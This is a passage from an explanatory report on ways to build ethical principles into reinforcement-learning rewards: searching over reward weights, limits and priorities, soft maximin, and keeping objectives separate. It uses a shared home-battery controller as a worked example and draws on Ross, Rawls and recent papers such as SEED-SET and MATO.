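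Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The table compares two candidates when the best score so far is 0.62.

| Candidate | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 0.62 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.05 | 34% | 0.0115 |
| Second | 0.63 | 0.01 | 84% | 0.0108 |

The search tries the first candidate, although it will probably score below 0.62. The second is likely to score above 0.62, but only by about 0.01. If the first candidate beats 0.62, the improvement will be 0.03 on average. Otherwise, the designers still have the weights that scored 0.62.

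Another common rule adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean and picks the candidate with the highest total. It would choose the first candidate if the multiple is above 0.75 and the second if it is below. Stenger and colleagues find that no rule is clearly best. They also warn that the standard formula for expected improvement assumes that repeating a trial gives the same score, which is rarely true in reinforcement learning.

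A poor trial of the controller in a simulator wastes only computing time, but in the real neighbourhood residents would have to put up with the results. Stenger and colleagues distinguish constrained searches, in which only the final choice must stay within set limits, from safe searches, in which every trial must. A safe search has to start from settings the designers already know are safe.

### The judgement inside the outer measure

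The search maximises whatever score the designers give it, so their choice of outer measure decides which policy the residents get. The table applies four possible measures to A, B and C, the only policies that linear weights can rank first.

| Outer measure | A | B | C | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three principles | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 | A |
| Autonomy alone | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | B |
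| Sustainability alone | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | C |
| Lowest of the three scores | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Tie |

Even if the designers score controllers with a balanced formula, such as 0.5 for equity, 0.3 for autonomy and 0.2 for sustainability, someone still has to justify those weights. No controller can score higher on the formula than one trained on the same weights, if training works perfectly, so the search can do no better than return the weights the designers chose.

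This objection has less force when people agree on what success means. *Reinforcement Learning-Enhanced Botnet Defense System in Grid Topology Networks* (Kamilin, Yamaguchi and Yoshioka, 2026) trains agents to protect a simulated network from malicious software. An agent wins if it removes or contains every infection, and it loses if an infection reaches the edge of the network or time runs out. Its reward also includes smaller terms, such as a bonus for blocking a path, which the researchers adjust to help it win. Nobody has a moral stake in the size of that bonus. The objection keeps its force for equity, which has no comparable definition of winning.

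Moving the judgement from the weights to the outer measure can still make it easier to discuss. Residents may find it easier to debate the number of homes without heating on the coldest night than a weight of 0.3. The outer measure also doesn't have to be a sum of rewards from each step, because the search uses only one score for each finished controller. The designers of the delivery truck could score it by the lower of its two clients' totals, which ordinary training couldn't handle.

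The truck would still train on a weighted sum, however, which limits the policies the search can find. *FairDICE* (2025) gives a small example with two actions. The first action scores 1 on the first objective and 4 on the second, while the second action scores 3 and 1. The outer measure is Nash social welfare, which ranks policies by the product of their scores. The best policy takes the first action 7 times in 12, for average scores of 1.83 and 2.75 and a product of about 5.04. Always taking the first action gives a product of 4, and always taking the second gives 3. Linear weights favour the first action when the weight on the first objective is below 0.6 and the second action when it is above 0.6. At exactly 0.6, every policy ties, so training does not favour the best mixture, and a search over linear weights would probably find no product higher than 4.

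Published examples of searching for ethical or fairness weights this way appear to be scarce. The closest recent one, *Uncertain Multi-Objective Recommendation via Orthogonal Meta-Learning Enhanced Bayesian Optimization* (2025), sets separate diversity and fairness weights for each user of a recommender system that doesn't use reinforcement learning. The paper rejects grid search because the relationship between weights and results is too uncertain, and learning the weights during training because some objectives can deteriorate. But the search still maximises a function that combines accuracy, diversity and fairness, so the designers have to decide how to combine them. Other recent work takes weights from people without an adaptive search. *REMOR* (2025), for example, fits the reward weights for an automated peer reviewer to human preferences before training.

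### Learning the measure from comparisons

If nobody can write down the outer measure, people can compare outcomes while a model learns what they value. Researchers call this preferential Bayesian optimisation. In its basic form, a person compares two finished designs, and a single model predicts how much they would like any other design. For the battery, this would mean training two controllers before each new comparison.

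*Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo and colleagues, 2022) reduces the waiting by using two Gaussian processes. The first predicts the outcomes of a design, and the second predicts how much the person values those outcomes. In the battery's case, the design would be a set of weights, and the outcomes would be the controller's scores on equity, autonomy and sustainability. The method alternates between asking a batch of questions and running a batch of trials. Because the first model can generate plausible outcomes to ask about, residents can answer many questions without waiting for another controller to finish training.

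Unlike MORAL, the second model doesn't assume that people add up weighted scores. It can represent someone who prefers a middling value to either extreme, or a resident who likes the compromise policy D best. A search over linear weights still couldn't train D. But if the residents' views weren't what the designers expected, the designers could refit the second model and reuse the results of every completed training run.

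Lin and colleagues ask about the pair of policies whose better member has the highest expected value. Suppose the model gives policies A and C a value of 0.6 each for a particular resident, with a standard deviation of 0.1 and independent errors. The better of the two has an expected value of about 0.66. If A were paired with a policy valued at 0.3, with the same uncertainty, the figure would be about 0.60, because A is almost certainly the better policy. The question about A and C is more useful because the answer could change which policy the designers choose. Lin and colleagues prove that if people answer without error, this rule picks the question whose answer is expected to improve the final choice the most. If people make mistakes, the loss is limited and grows with the amount of error.

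They tested the method on problems such as designing a safe vehicle, using simulated people who gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. With 75 comparisons, it consistently found better designs than the basic form of preferential optimisation, and only a search that knew the person's true values did better. Asking all 75 questions after the first batch of trials worked about as well as spreading them over three rounds, which is encouraging for designers who can gather residents only once. But the simulated people had fixed values and made only random errors, and the repeated kidney surveys suggest real people are less consistent.

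*Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback* (Kayal, Vakili and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the number of comparisons needed to find a nearly optimal option grows at the same rate as the number of numerical scores needed. That number can still be large. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) combines preferential optimisation with the neural networks used to fine-tune language models. One of its tests, on a standard mathematical function with ten inputs, allowed 4,000 comparisons, far more than any resident would answer.

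### SEED-SET

*SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most developed ethical application of these ideas, tests autonomous systems rather than training them. It searches for scenarios that reveal how a system behaves on ethically important matters, varying the system's surroundings or set-up while keeping its policy fixed. Like Lin and colleagues' method, it uses two layers of Gaussian processes. The first predicts measurable results, such as cost or fire damage, from the scenario. The second learns from pairwise comparisons to predict how a stakeholder would judge those results.

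SEED-SET chooses the next scenarios by adding three quantities: how much a test would reveal about the measurable results, how much it would reveal about the stakeholder's preferences, and how highly the stakeholder is expected to rate the result. Using only the expected rating would keep the search near scenarios that already look promising, while leaving it out would use up trials on scenarios that nobody cares about. In the fire test described below, using all three gave better results than either partial version.

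One of the three main applications resembles the battery. It places small local energy units on standard model power networks with 5 and 30 connection points. It then measures how even the voltage is, what the units cost, how well they serve neglected areas and how resilient the network is. In another, a drone decides whether to spray fire retardant on burning buildings or keep exploring. The third plans routes through a city with schools and busy pedestrian areas.

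SEED-SET scored higher than random testing and several other methods in these applications. Parashar and colleagues report up to twice as many of the most relevant test cases and 1.25 times the coverage of possible scenarios. The two layers mattered most in large problems. On the small network, a single Gaussian process that mapped scenarios directly to judgements also beat random testing, but it failed on the larger network, where each scenario had 40 settings.

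In the main tests, the language model GPT-4o compared each pair of results in place of stakeholders, following criteria that the researchers had written. For the power networks, they told it to put service to neglected areas first and cost second, and to ignore voltage fairness and resilience. For the fire drone, they told it to prefer scenarios with more chemical damage and a greater risk of the fire spreading, because they wanted difficult tests. A high score in the drone tests therefore shows that SEED-SET found such scenarios, not that the drone performed well.

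The researchers also wrote the formula that scored the results, and it doesn't quite match GPT-4o's instructions. GPT-4o had to choose the power scenario with the higher priority score, which measures service to neglected areas. If the two scores were within 0.5 of each other, it had to choose the cheaper scenario. The formula subtracts half the cost from the priority score. If one scenario has 1 more point for priority and 3 more for cost, GPT-4o should choose it under the instructions, but the formula ranks it lower by 0.5. Parashar and colleagues checked the formula against a ranking based on GPT-4o's own choices and found that the trends roughly matched.

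Parashar and colleagues also varied the language model, its randomness setting and the wording of the instructions in the fire test. Average scores stayed between 5.23 and 5.40, well within the normal variation between runs. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on one exact prompt, but not that fire crews or residents would make the same choices. The one comparison with human data used a survey of travel between Sydney and Melbourne, with GPT-4o judging which travellers would prefer to fly. The cases it chose had an average travel time of 115, close to the 125 for people who flew, but an average wait of 87 instead of 47. The researchers blame their simulator for the longer waits.

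Another of their tests shows how a list of stakeholders can act as a set of weights. They told GPT-4o to find a fair compromise between a policymaker, a utility operator, a community advocate and a market operator. At first, both operators cared about cost. When the researchers removed cost from the utility operator's concerns, the search moved to more expensive scenarios that served neglected areas better. They hadn't changed any numerical weights, but now only the market operator cared about cost.

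SEED-SET could complement a search for weights. After training a controller, the battery's designers could use SEED-SET to look for weather and demand patterns in which the controller treats some homes badly. They would have to list every relevant measurement in advance, and the method assumes that each stakeholder answers honestly and has fixed preferences.

### Plateaus and jumps

Each trial of a set of reward weights requires a training run, and may require several because training is noisy. With three runs each, the battery's 30 trials would take more than three weeks. One way to avoid retraining is to build a policy that takes the weights as an input, so that people can adjust them afterwards. *Social robot navigation* (Alyassi, Cadena and colleagues, 2025), a review of robots that move among people, describes a system with adjustable weights that learns them from human feedback, using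 a Bayesian neural network in place of a Gaussian process.

Many trials may also be redundant. Weights of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) both select policy A, so designers who have trained with the first set learn nothing from training with the second. With only three reachable policies, there can be at most three different scores on any outer measure, however many weights the designers try.

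The score can jump where the best policy changes. Suppose the designers keep autonomy's weight at 0.2 and use equity as the outer measure. With an equity weight of 0.3, the controller learns policy C and scores 0.4. With a weight of 0.4, it learns A and scores 0.9. A Gaussian process fitted to these two results would predict a score of around 0.65 halfway between them, but no reachable policy has that score. Frazier lists continuity among the method's usual assumptions, meaning that a tiny change in the settings should never make the score jump. Some kernels allow rougher curves than others, but the common ones still describe continuous functions.

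With imperfect training, some runs near the switching point may produce A and others C, so the average score changes more gradually. But the individual scores there are then very noisy, and the usual model assumes the same amount of noise everywhere. Splitting the problem into two layers also helps a little. People's values probably change smoothly with the outcomes, so the jumps affect only the layer that predicts outcomes from weights.

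Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) ran into the plateau problem in *Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization*, while searching for rewards that would explain an expert's behaviour. Their method, BO-IRL, scores a reward by how likely the expert's actions would be under the policy it produces. Very different rewards can produce the same policy and so get the same score, but standard kernels treat them as unrelated because their parameter values are far apart. On a small grid where an agent collects coins, the standard kernels still estimated the scores poorly after 30 trials.

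Their remedy is to compare rewards by how they rate behaviour. For each expert path, they generate random paths with the same starting point and length, and calculate

ρ = exp(R) / (exp(R) + the sum of exp(R′) over the random paths)

where R is the reward's total for the expert path and R′ is its total for a random one. If the expert path earns 3 and two random paths earn 1 and 0, ρ is about 0.84. Adding 2 points to every step of every path changes the reward's numbers but not the best policy. All the totals rise by the same amount, so ρ is still 0.84. The search then measures the distance between rewards by their values of ρ, and a standard kernel works much better.

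This remedy would only partly help the battery's designers. They would need examples of expert behaviour, and Balakrishnan and colleagues assume a policy that favours better paths but sometimes takes worse ones. Doubling every reward makes such a policy favour the best paths more strongly, which changes ρ. In the example, ρ rises from 0.84 to 0.98, although the best path is the same. Two sets of weights that both select policy A would therefore usually have different values of ρ, so the search could still waste trials testing both.

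With so few reachable policies, the designers may not need a statistical model. They could probably find A, B and C by trying a handful of widely spaced weights, and the residents could then compare the three directly. Bayesian optimisation is more useful when many policies are reachable and differ only slightly, because the scores then change almost smoothly with the weights.

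## Treating principles as limits or priorities instead of weighted terms

A weighted sum lets a large enough gain on one principle offset a loss on another, however designers obtain the weights. Some philosophers and engineers object to any such tradeoff, arguing that some duties should not be traded for other gains, or that some values have no common measure, so no weight could be correct. Engineers can instead use limits, which a system may not cross, or priorities, which determine which principle comes first.

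### Duties that are not amounts of good

In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, the philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) argues against the view that the right act is whichever one produces the most good. He imagines that he could do equal amounts of good by keeping a promise or by helping someone he had promised nothing. If only the amount of good mattered, either act would do, but Ross has no doubt that he should keep the promise. He objects that judging acts only by the good they produce treats our neighbours only as people we might benefit, when they may also be our creditors, friends or children.

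Ross calls claims of this kind prima facie duties, meaning that each would be our actual duty if no other moral consideration applied. His list covers keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not harming others. He considers the duty not to harm stricter than the duty to help, since we should not in general kill one person to keep another alive.

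A defender of weights could add a reward term for promises, which would break the tie in the right direction. But Ross also holds that no principle lets us work out what is right overall from a list of prima facie duties. He compares this to judging a poem, where nobody calculates the beauty of the whole from its particular merits and defects. A fixed set of weights would be such a principle, and so would a fixed ranking. Ross would break a trivial appointment to prevent a serious accident, so promises do not always come before helping.

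John Rawls accepted a fixed ranking for a narrower purpose. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), equal basic liberties come before fair equality of opportunity, which comes before improving the economic position of the worst-off. Under reasonably favourable conditions, a society may not give up basic liberties to become richer. Rawls called this lexical priority, because a dictionary uses the second letter of a word only to order words that share the first. He conceded that such a ranking could not be exactly right in general. He also thought it workable only if people can fully satisfy the higher principle before turning to the next. If maximising total happiness came first, the lower principles would never count, because no society would ever finish maximising it.

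### Values without a common measure

Philosophers call two things incommensurable when they "lack a common measure", though Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, warns that the term covers many loosely related ideas. Here it means that neither thing is better and that they are not equally good either. The best-known example comes from Joseph Raz, who imagined a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the reasoning behind it, which Ruth Chang named the small-improvement argument:

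1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. A slightly improved legal career is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.

If the two original careers were equally good, the improvement would have put law ahead. It did not, so they are not equally good.

A resident might likewise be unable to choose between battery policies B and C, which favour autonomy and sustainability respectively. If an engineer raises C's sustainability score from 0.90 to 0.91, the resident might still be unable to choose. No weights can represent both responses, because any weights that made B and C tie would put the improved C ahead. Using a product or minimum instead of a weighted sum doesn't help in general, because any formula that gives each policy a single number must score one higher or make them equal.

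This also casts doubt on an earlier calculation, in which two reported ties fixed a resident's weights to three decimal places. A resident who reports a tie may mean "equally good" or "I can't compare them", and the equations hold only for the first meaning. Designers could check which the resident means by improving one policy slightly and asking again.

Many philosophers resist the argument. Some think the careers do have a ranking and we just don't know it. Others, including John Broome, think "better than" is vague. It has borderline cases, as "bald" does, so one of the ordinary relations may hold even though it is indeterminate which. Chang herself thinks such options are comparable by a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". She argues that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and that they weren't equally creative. But Mozart was clearly more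 creative than some bad sculptor, and a series of small improvements leads from that sculptor to Michelangelo. She finds it implausible that one small step in the series could make comparison with Mozart impossible.

For the battery's designers, the vagueness view would suggest a range of acceptable weights rather than an exact set. Incommensurability, if real, would be a stronger objection to weights, but it wouldn't justify strict priorities, because a strict order also ranks every pair of policies unless they tie on every principle. Limits fit incommensurability somewhat better, because people can judge each principle on its own scale, but designers still need a way to choose among the policies that meet every limit.

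### Limits and the multiplier

The standard model for limits is the constrained Markov decision process, in which each action has a reward and one or more costs. The system maximises its expected total reward while keeping each expected total cost at or below its own cap.

In the battery example, the designers could require at least 0.55 on both equity and autonomy and then maximise sustainability. Policy A fails on autonomy, B fails on equity and C fails on both. Only D, the compromise policy, meets both limits, so it is chosen even though no linear weights can rank it first.

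Training with a limit usually involves a number called a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. Suppose for the moment that only equity has a limit. The controller trains on

sustainability + λ × equity

and after each round the designers' software updates the multiplier:

new λ = old λ + step size × (0.55 − equity score)

If the result is negative, the software sets λ to 0. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) uses this rule with a small tolerance added.

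With λ at 0, the controller learns C, whose equity score of 0.4 is 0.15 below the required minimum of 0.55. If the step size is 1, λ rises by 0.15 each round while C remains in use. After six rounds λ reaches 0.90, where A's total of 1.31 beats C's 1.26. A's equity score is 0.35 above the minimum, so λ falls to 0.55 and the controller returns to C. With smaller and smaller steps, λ settles at 0.8, where A and C tie. Running A on 30% of days and C on 70% then gives an average equity score of exactly 0.55.

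The multiplier λ is a weight. Dividing 0.8 and 1 by their sum gives weights of 0.44 for equity and 0.56 for sustainability. The designers chose the limit, and the limit and the available policies determined the weight. If the limit were above 0.9, no policy could meet it, and λ would keep rising.

With limits on both equity and autonomy, the multipliers settle at 0.8 and 1. Together with sustainability's 1, they are equivalent to weights of 0.286, 0.357 and 0.357, the same weights that the resident's two ties produced. At these weights, A, B and C tie and D is slightly behind, so the best controller never uses D. It runs A on 30% of days, B on 30% and C on 40%, which averages 0.55 on equity, 0.55 on autonomy and 0.63 on sustainability. Its sustainability score beats D's 0.5, but it breaks at least one limit every day.

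The limits select D only if they apply to each day or each policy, not to the long-run average. Designers who want to guarantee residents a minimum have to specify it in the problem. Singh and colleagues' cap on violations within an episode is a limit of this stricter kind.

Some duties don't fit the model well. Dargasz gives the example of a person stuck in the water but in no danger of drowning. A robot has a duty to pull the person out eventually, but no finite wait violates that duty, so a cap on violations can't enforce it. She suggests treating rescue as a task the robot must switch to, rather than as a limit on how it delivers packages.

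### Strict order

To set a limit, designers need to know roughly what is achievable. Skalse and colleagues avoid this requirement by training for the policy that comes first in the lexicographic order.

One version of their method keeps a separate estimate of every reward for each available action. It discards any action whose estimate for the first reward is more than a small tolerance below the best, then filters the remaining actions in the same way for each later reward in order. Another version, for policies that a neural network represents directly, uses multipliers. It improves the first reward, treats the level reached as a limit, and improves the second reward more slowly within that limit. At each step, the network trains on a weighted sum of the rewards. The training process adjusts the weights, whereas Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues had to calculate the weights that reproduce a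 strict order.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the action-by-action version converges on the right policy in finite problems if the tolerance is smaller than the smallest gap between any two actions' true values, but nobody knows that gap in advance. For any tolerance, the eventual loss on the first reward is at most the tolerance divided by (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For example, a tolerance of 0.01 with γ at 0.9 allows a loss of up to 0.1.

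On randomly generated problems, learning time grew more slowly than the number of rewards. That is encouraging, because the convex-hull calculation quickly becomes unmanageable. Results were more varied in tests that ranked a safety cost first and task reward second. In a grid with unsafe squares, where the agent was sometimes moved at random, the safest algorithm earned no task reward. Two other lexicographic algorithms were about as safe as two of the constrained methods and earned more reward.

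The third test put a car at a busy junction. All the algorithms collided about as often as a car acting at random, but they learned to reach the destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because the system falls back on its second goal when the first is too hard. If the first goal is a moral one, many people would prefer the car to stop.

### Thresholds and soft maximin

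A thresholded lexicographic rule combines priorities with limits. It counts a higher goal only up to a set level, so policies above that level tie and are compared on the next goal. Suppose the order is equity, autonomy and sustainability, with thresholds of 0.55 on the first two. A and D tie on equity and beat the others, but only D reaches the autonomy threshold, so D wins. With thresholds of 0.7, A would win on equity alone, because D scores only 0.6 on equity. Hard limits of 0.7 on both equity and autonomy would rule out all four policies.

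Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, object that designers may not know the right threshold in advance. They also doubt that a goal should have high priority just below the threshold and none just above it. Maximin means maximising the lowest score, and their "soft" version pays most attention to low scores without ignoring the rest. It transforms each score x and then adds the results. Their best-performing transformation is

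ln(x + 1) if x is positive, and 1 − exp(−x) otherwise

where ln is the natural logarithm. Gains count for less as they grow, and losses count for more. A loss of 1 on one goal transforms to about −1.7, and a gain of about 4.6 on another goal makes up for it. A loss of 3 transforms to about −19, and making up for it would take a gain of more than 190 million. Compensation is still possible on paper, but for large losses it has almost no practical effect.

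Smith and colleagues compared this function with an equally weighted sum and a threshold rule in four small grid worlds. Each agent had a task and a penalty for side effects, such as leaving a door open or pushing a box into a corner where it couldn't be retrieved. The table gives average scores during training, with points deducted for lasting damage.

| Task | Weighted sum | Threshold | Soft maximin |
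|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying breakable bottles | 1.48 | 1.81 | 6.54 |
| Passing through doors | −0.47 | 3.87 | 4.38 |
| Moving a box | −14.97 | 10.76 | −10.29 |
| Carrying unbreakable bottles | 28.76 | 27.09 | 27.99 |

The weighted sum did best only with unbreakable bottles, which the agent could pick up again after dropping. Soft maximin beat the threshold rule on three tasks because it learned faster, but the two methods performed equally well on those tasks after training. Soft maximin did far worse with the box.

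Both methods depend on units, so the choice of zero point and scale has much the same effect as weights in a sum. When the researchers shrank the side-effect penalties to a tenth of their size in the box task, the threshold rule's score fell from 10.76 to −14.95. For the battery, soft maximin selects A if the designers use the original scores. If they measure each score from 0.55 and multiply the difference by 10, D scores about 0.16 and A about −2.6, so soft maximin selects D.

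### Choosing among duties by explicit reasons

Another approach resolves moral conflicts without summing weighted terms. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) proposed adding the philosopher John Horty's logic of reasons to a reinforcement learning system, and Dargasz built and tested a version for her package-delivery robot.

The robot's reasons are rules that link a fact to a duty. If someone is on the bridge, it must not push them off, and if someone is in the water, it must rescue them. Like Ross's prima facie duties, these rules can be overridden by others. At each step, the robot identifies the relevant facts and the duties that follow, and checks whether any action would satisfy them all. If none would, it follows the higher-ranked rule, or picks at random if it has no ranking. When the robot has a duty to rescue, a separately trained rescue policy takes control. Under a duty not to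 push, it can continue its delivery but cannot take any action likely to push someone.

The robot starts with no rules and learns them from a "moral judge", which could be a group of stakeholders. When the judge disapproves of an action, it names the duty that the robot neglected and the fact that created that duty. If the robot has no rule linking the two, it adds one. It then ranks that rule above the ones it had followed. In Dargasz's tests, a simple program acted as the judge and taught the robot to put rescue first.

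Treating principles as limits or priorities makes the robot's mistakes easier to diagnose. It pushed someone off the bridge in 44 test episodes, and these were exactly the episodes in which it had detected a conflict between the two duties. The weighted robot did better, but nobody could tell from its weights why it acted as it did.

But a fixed ranking doesn't respond to the odds. In another test, each of 1,000 episodes began with one person in the water and another blocking the way, and a collision had a 50% chance of pushing the second person in. When the first person had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the robot pushed someone into the water 456 times and rescued people 761 times. When that chance was 30%, it pushed someone in 450 times and rescued people 413 times. Dargasz defends the ranking as reasonable for a judge who doesn't know these probabilities, but accepts that the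 results may make people resent it. Horty's framework also allows rankings that depend on circumstances, which would be closer to Ross's view, but Dargasz's robot doesn't use them.

### Numbers, trivial gains and impossible demands

Defenders of weights point out that limits need numbers too. If the battery's designers require at least 0.40 on both equity and autonomy, all four policies pass and C is chosen because it scores highest on sustainability. From 0.41 to 0.60, only D passes, and above 0.60 no policy does. A small disagreement over a limit can therefore matter as much as one over a weight. Defenders of limits usually reply that people can justify some limits directly, such as a legal minimum temperature for a rented flat. The designers can also set a limit on equity without first deciding how much sustainability to give up for it, although the multiplier will later show the rate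 at which they are trading one for the other.

Strict priority also lets a trivial gain on the first goal outweigh any gain on the others. In the earlier solar-panel example, putting sustainability first meant giving up 0.5 on equity to gain 0.01 on sustainability. Dargasz found a milder case in her own tests, where a person was stuck in the water but not drowning. A slightly longer route would have let the robot deliver its package on the way to the rescue, but both her robot and the weighted one, which she had trained to put ethics first, took the shortest route to the person. She thinks the detour would probably have been permissible.

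One remedy is a tolerance that treats nearly equal scores as ties, but it can make choices erratic. Suppose sustainability comes first with a tolerance of 0.02, then equity, and there are three policies:

| Policy | Sustainability | Equity |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.900 | 0.5 |
| Q | 0.885 | 0.6 |
| R | 0.870 | 0.7 |

P and Q are within 0.02 of the best sustainability score, so Q wins on equity. If P becomes unavailable, Q has the best score, R is now within 0.02 of it, and R wins on equity. Removing P changes the result even though P would not have been chosen. A fixed threshold avoids this, and it fits Rawls's condition that people be able to satisfy the higher principle. However, improvements above the threshold don't count unless a later step rewards them.

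Several limits may also be impossible to meet together. In the bridge example, Dargasz notes that allowing no pushing and no drowning could rule out every action. None of the four battery policies scores 0.55 on all three principles, although the daily mixture of A, B and C does so on average. Designers can relax a limit. Dargasz suggests keeping the limit on pushing at zero while tolerating a small amount of drowning, on the view that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Designers can also rank the limits, so that the system meets as many as possible in order of importance. Either way, they have to decide which principle to compromise, and it is better to decide before the controller faces a conflict.

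## Keeping the objectives separate and leaving the weights open

Designers normally set weights, limits and priorities before training, when they know least about how the finished system will behave. They also may not know who will use it, and the users may disagree or change their minds. Designers can instead keep the reward terms separate during training and prepare the system for many possible weights. People can then choose the weights, or choose directly among trained policies, once they can see the results of each choice.

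### Whether one number is enough

The best-known dispute about separate rewards began with *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which argues that maximising a single reward in a rich environment could produce most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence. Its best example is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go from a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. Earlier researchers had studied openings, tactics and endgames separately, each with its own objective, and had struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned them together. It also learned to balance competing aims, such as influence and territory, by how much they helped it win, so nobody had to specify their relative weights.

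Silver and colleagues add that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. They regard multi-objective learning as a special case and say that solutions to special cases don't usually generalise.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, make the opposite argument about generality. A scalar reward is a single number, or a list with one entry, so a method that handles lists of rewards can also handle scalar ones, but not the reverse. They also cite the policies that weighted sums can't reach, and lexicographic orders, which no single number can represent in general. In finite problems, though, suitable weights can select the lexicographically best policy.

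Their strongest argument is that keeping the scores separate makes it easier to adapt when priorities change. Suppose the battery's designers have recorded only that policy A earns 0.67 at weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the residents switch to weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the designers can't calculate A's new total, because many different sets of scores could have produced 0.67. With the separate scores for A and B, they can calculate that A now earns 0.52 and B earns 0.70, and switch to B immediately. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an agent can also follow the best policy for its current goal while learning about goals it might have later.

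They also draw on biology. Pain requires an immediate response and hunger can wait for hours or days, so they conclude that no single signal could combine the two. This argument is less convincing, because a single reward can depend on the animal's state and give a burn more weight than mild hunger.

A defender of single rewards could answer the argument about change in a similar way. The designers could let the controller observe the residents' current weights and reward it with the total under those weights, which is again a single number. But they would have to keep the terms separate to calculate it.

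AlphaZero is also a poor guide to ethical weights, because Go has an agreed definition of success and the shared battery doesn't. Silver and colleagues suggest that many different rewards could lead to similar abilities. If they are right, a controller could become very capable under almost any weights, so its skill would not be evidence that the weights were fair.

### A set of policies to choose from

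The most direct way to leave the weights open is to find the best policy for every possible set of weights. Each policy is best across a region of weights, so this doesn't require a separate training run for every set.

The battery's designers could start by giving all the weight to one principle at a time, which produces A, B and C. They would then calculate where the regions of these three policies meet:

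| Weights (equity, autonomy, sustainability) | Policies that tie | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | A and B | 0.65 |
| 0.444, 0, 0.556 | A and C | 0.678 |
| 0, 0.5, 0.5 | B and C | 0.65 |
| 0.286, 0.357, 0.357 | A, B and C | 0.579 |

Training at each of these points shows whether the designers have missed a policy. Within the region where A is best, a rival's lead over A changes at a constant rate as the weights change, so the lead is largest at one of the region's corners. A rival that beats A anywhere in the region must therefore also beat it at a corner. Seven perfect training runs would cover every possible set of weights, compared with 231 runs for the earlier grid search.

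The residents can now compare how each policy would treat their homes in January. If the designers use training methods that go beyond linear sums, they can also offer the compromise policy D. When the residents change their minds, they can pick another policy without any retraining. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that apologises and switches policies by itself when it detects that a person is displeased.

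A menu of policies works less well when it is long. The example of the car that avoided pedestrians and bumps already had 14 policies on its convex hull. Few people could compare hundreds of policies, so a large set would still need a method that narrows it down by asking the user questions.

### One policy with adjustable weights

Designers can also train a single policy that takes the weights as an input. In each training episode, the software picks a set of weights at random, gives it to the policy along with the state of the environment, and rewards the policy according to those weights. The policy learns how its behaviour should depend on them. The residents could then adjust the weights without retraining the policy. However, one neural network has to learn many behaviours, and it may perform poorly with weights that rarely came up in training.

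For language models, sharing one model across different weights can save a lot of training time. *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of balancing helpfulness and humour. Training separate models for different weights by reinforcement learning took about 144 hours, while RiC, a method that trains one model on examples labelled with preferences and weights, took 3.4 hours. Part of this difference is because RiC uses supervised training, which is faster than reinforcement learning, so sharing one model accounts for only some of the saving.

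An earlier proposal, *Rewarded soups* (2023), mixes models after training. The designers fine-tune a separate copy of the same starting model for each reward, then average the numbers inside the resulting networks:

mixed model = w₁ × model 1 + w₂ × model 2 + w₃ × model 3

A user who changes the weights gets a new mixture without further training. With ten rewards, the designers need only ten fine-tuned copies, however many mixtures people want to try. *Rewarded soups* reports that the method worked consistently across several large-scale tasks and could reduce the harm from a badly specified reward. But averaging two networks doesn't average their behaviour exactly, so a mixture may differ from a model trained on the same weighted rewards.

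### Adjusting weights while a model writes

MATO, Luo and colleagues' own method, needs no training at all. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The user describes each preference in plain language, such as a wish for concise answers, and gives it a starting weight. For each preference, MATO then scores every token by how much likelier the model is to choose it when instructed to follow that preference:

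score = β × log(probability with the instruction / probability without it)

where β sets the scale. Adding up the scores gives a rough measure of how well the text so far has served each preference. Before the next token, MATO recalculates the weights:

new weight ∝ starting weight × exp(−score so far / τ)

and rescales them to add up to 1. Preferences that the text has neglected gain weight, and the setting τ (tau) controls how far the weights can move from the user's own. Suppose the user gives expertise and accessibility 0.5 each, and their scores so far are 2 and 1. With τ at 1, the weights become 0.27 and 0.73. With τ at 10, they become 0.475 and 0.525.

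The adjustment can override a strong preference. If the user gives expertise a weight of 0.9 and accessibility 0.1, a lead of about 2.2 for expertise makes the two weights equal when τ is 1, the value Luo and colleagues used. A user who wants nine parts expertise to one part accessibility may not welcome the correction. The designers decided for the user that the formula would favour the worst-served preference, much as a maximin rule does.

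The main test used 945 questions, each with four preferences drawn from a list of 107, and the language model GPT-4o graded how well the answers met them. With the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, MATO scored at least 3 out of 5 on all four preferences in 73% of answers, compared with 66% when the researchers simply listed the preferences in the instructions. With a similar-sized Qwen model, the figures were 75% and 70%. A second language model, also used as a judge, gave rankings of the methods consistent with GPT-4o's. The gains are useful but modest. Every preference had the same starting weight, so the test doesn't measure how well MATO follows unequal weights.

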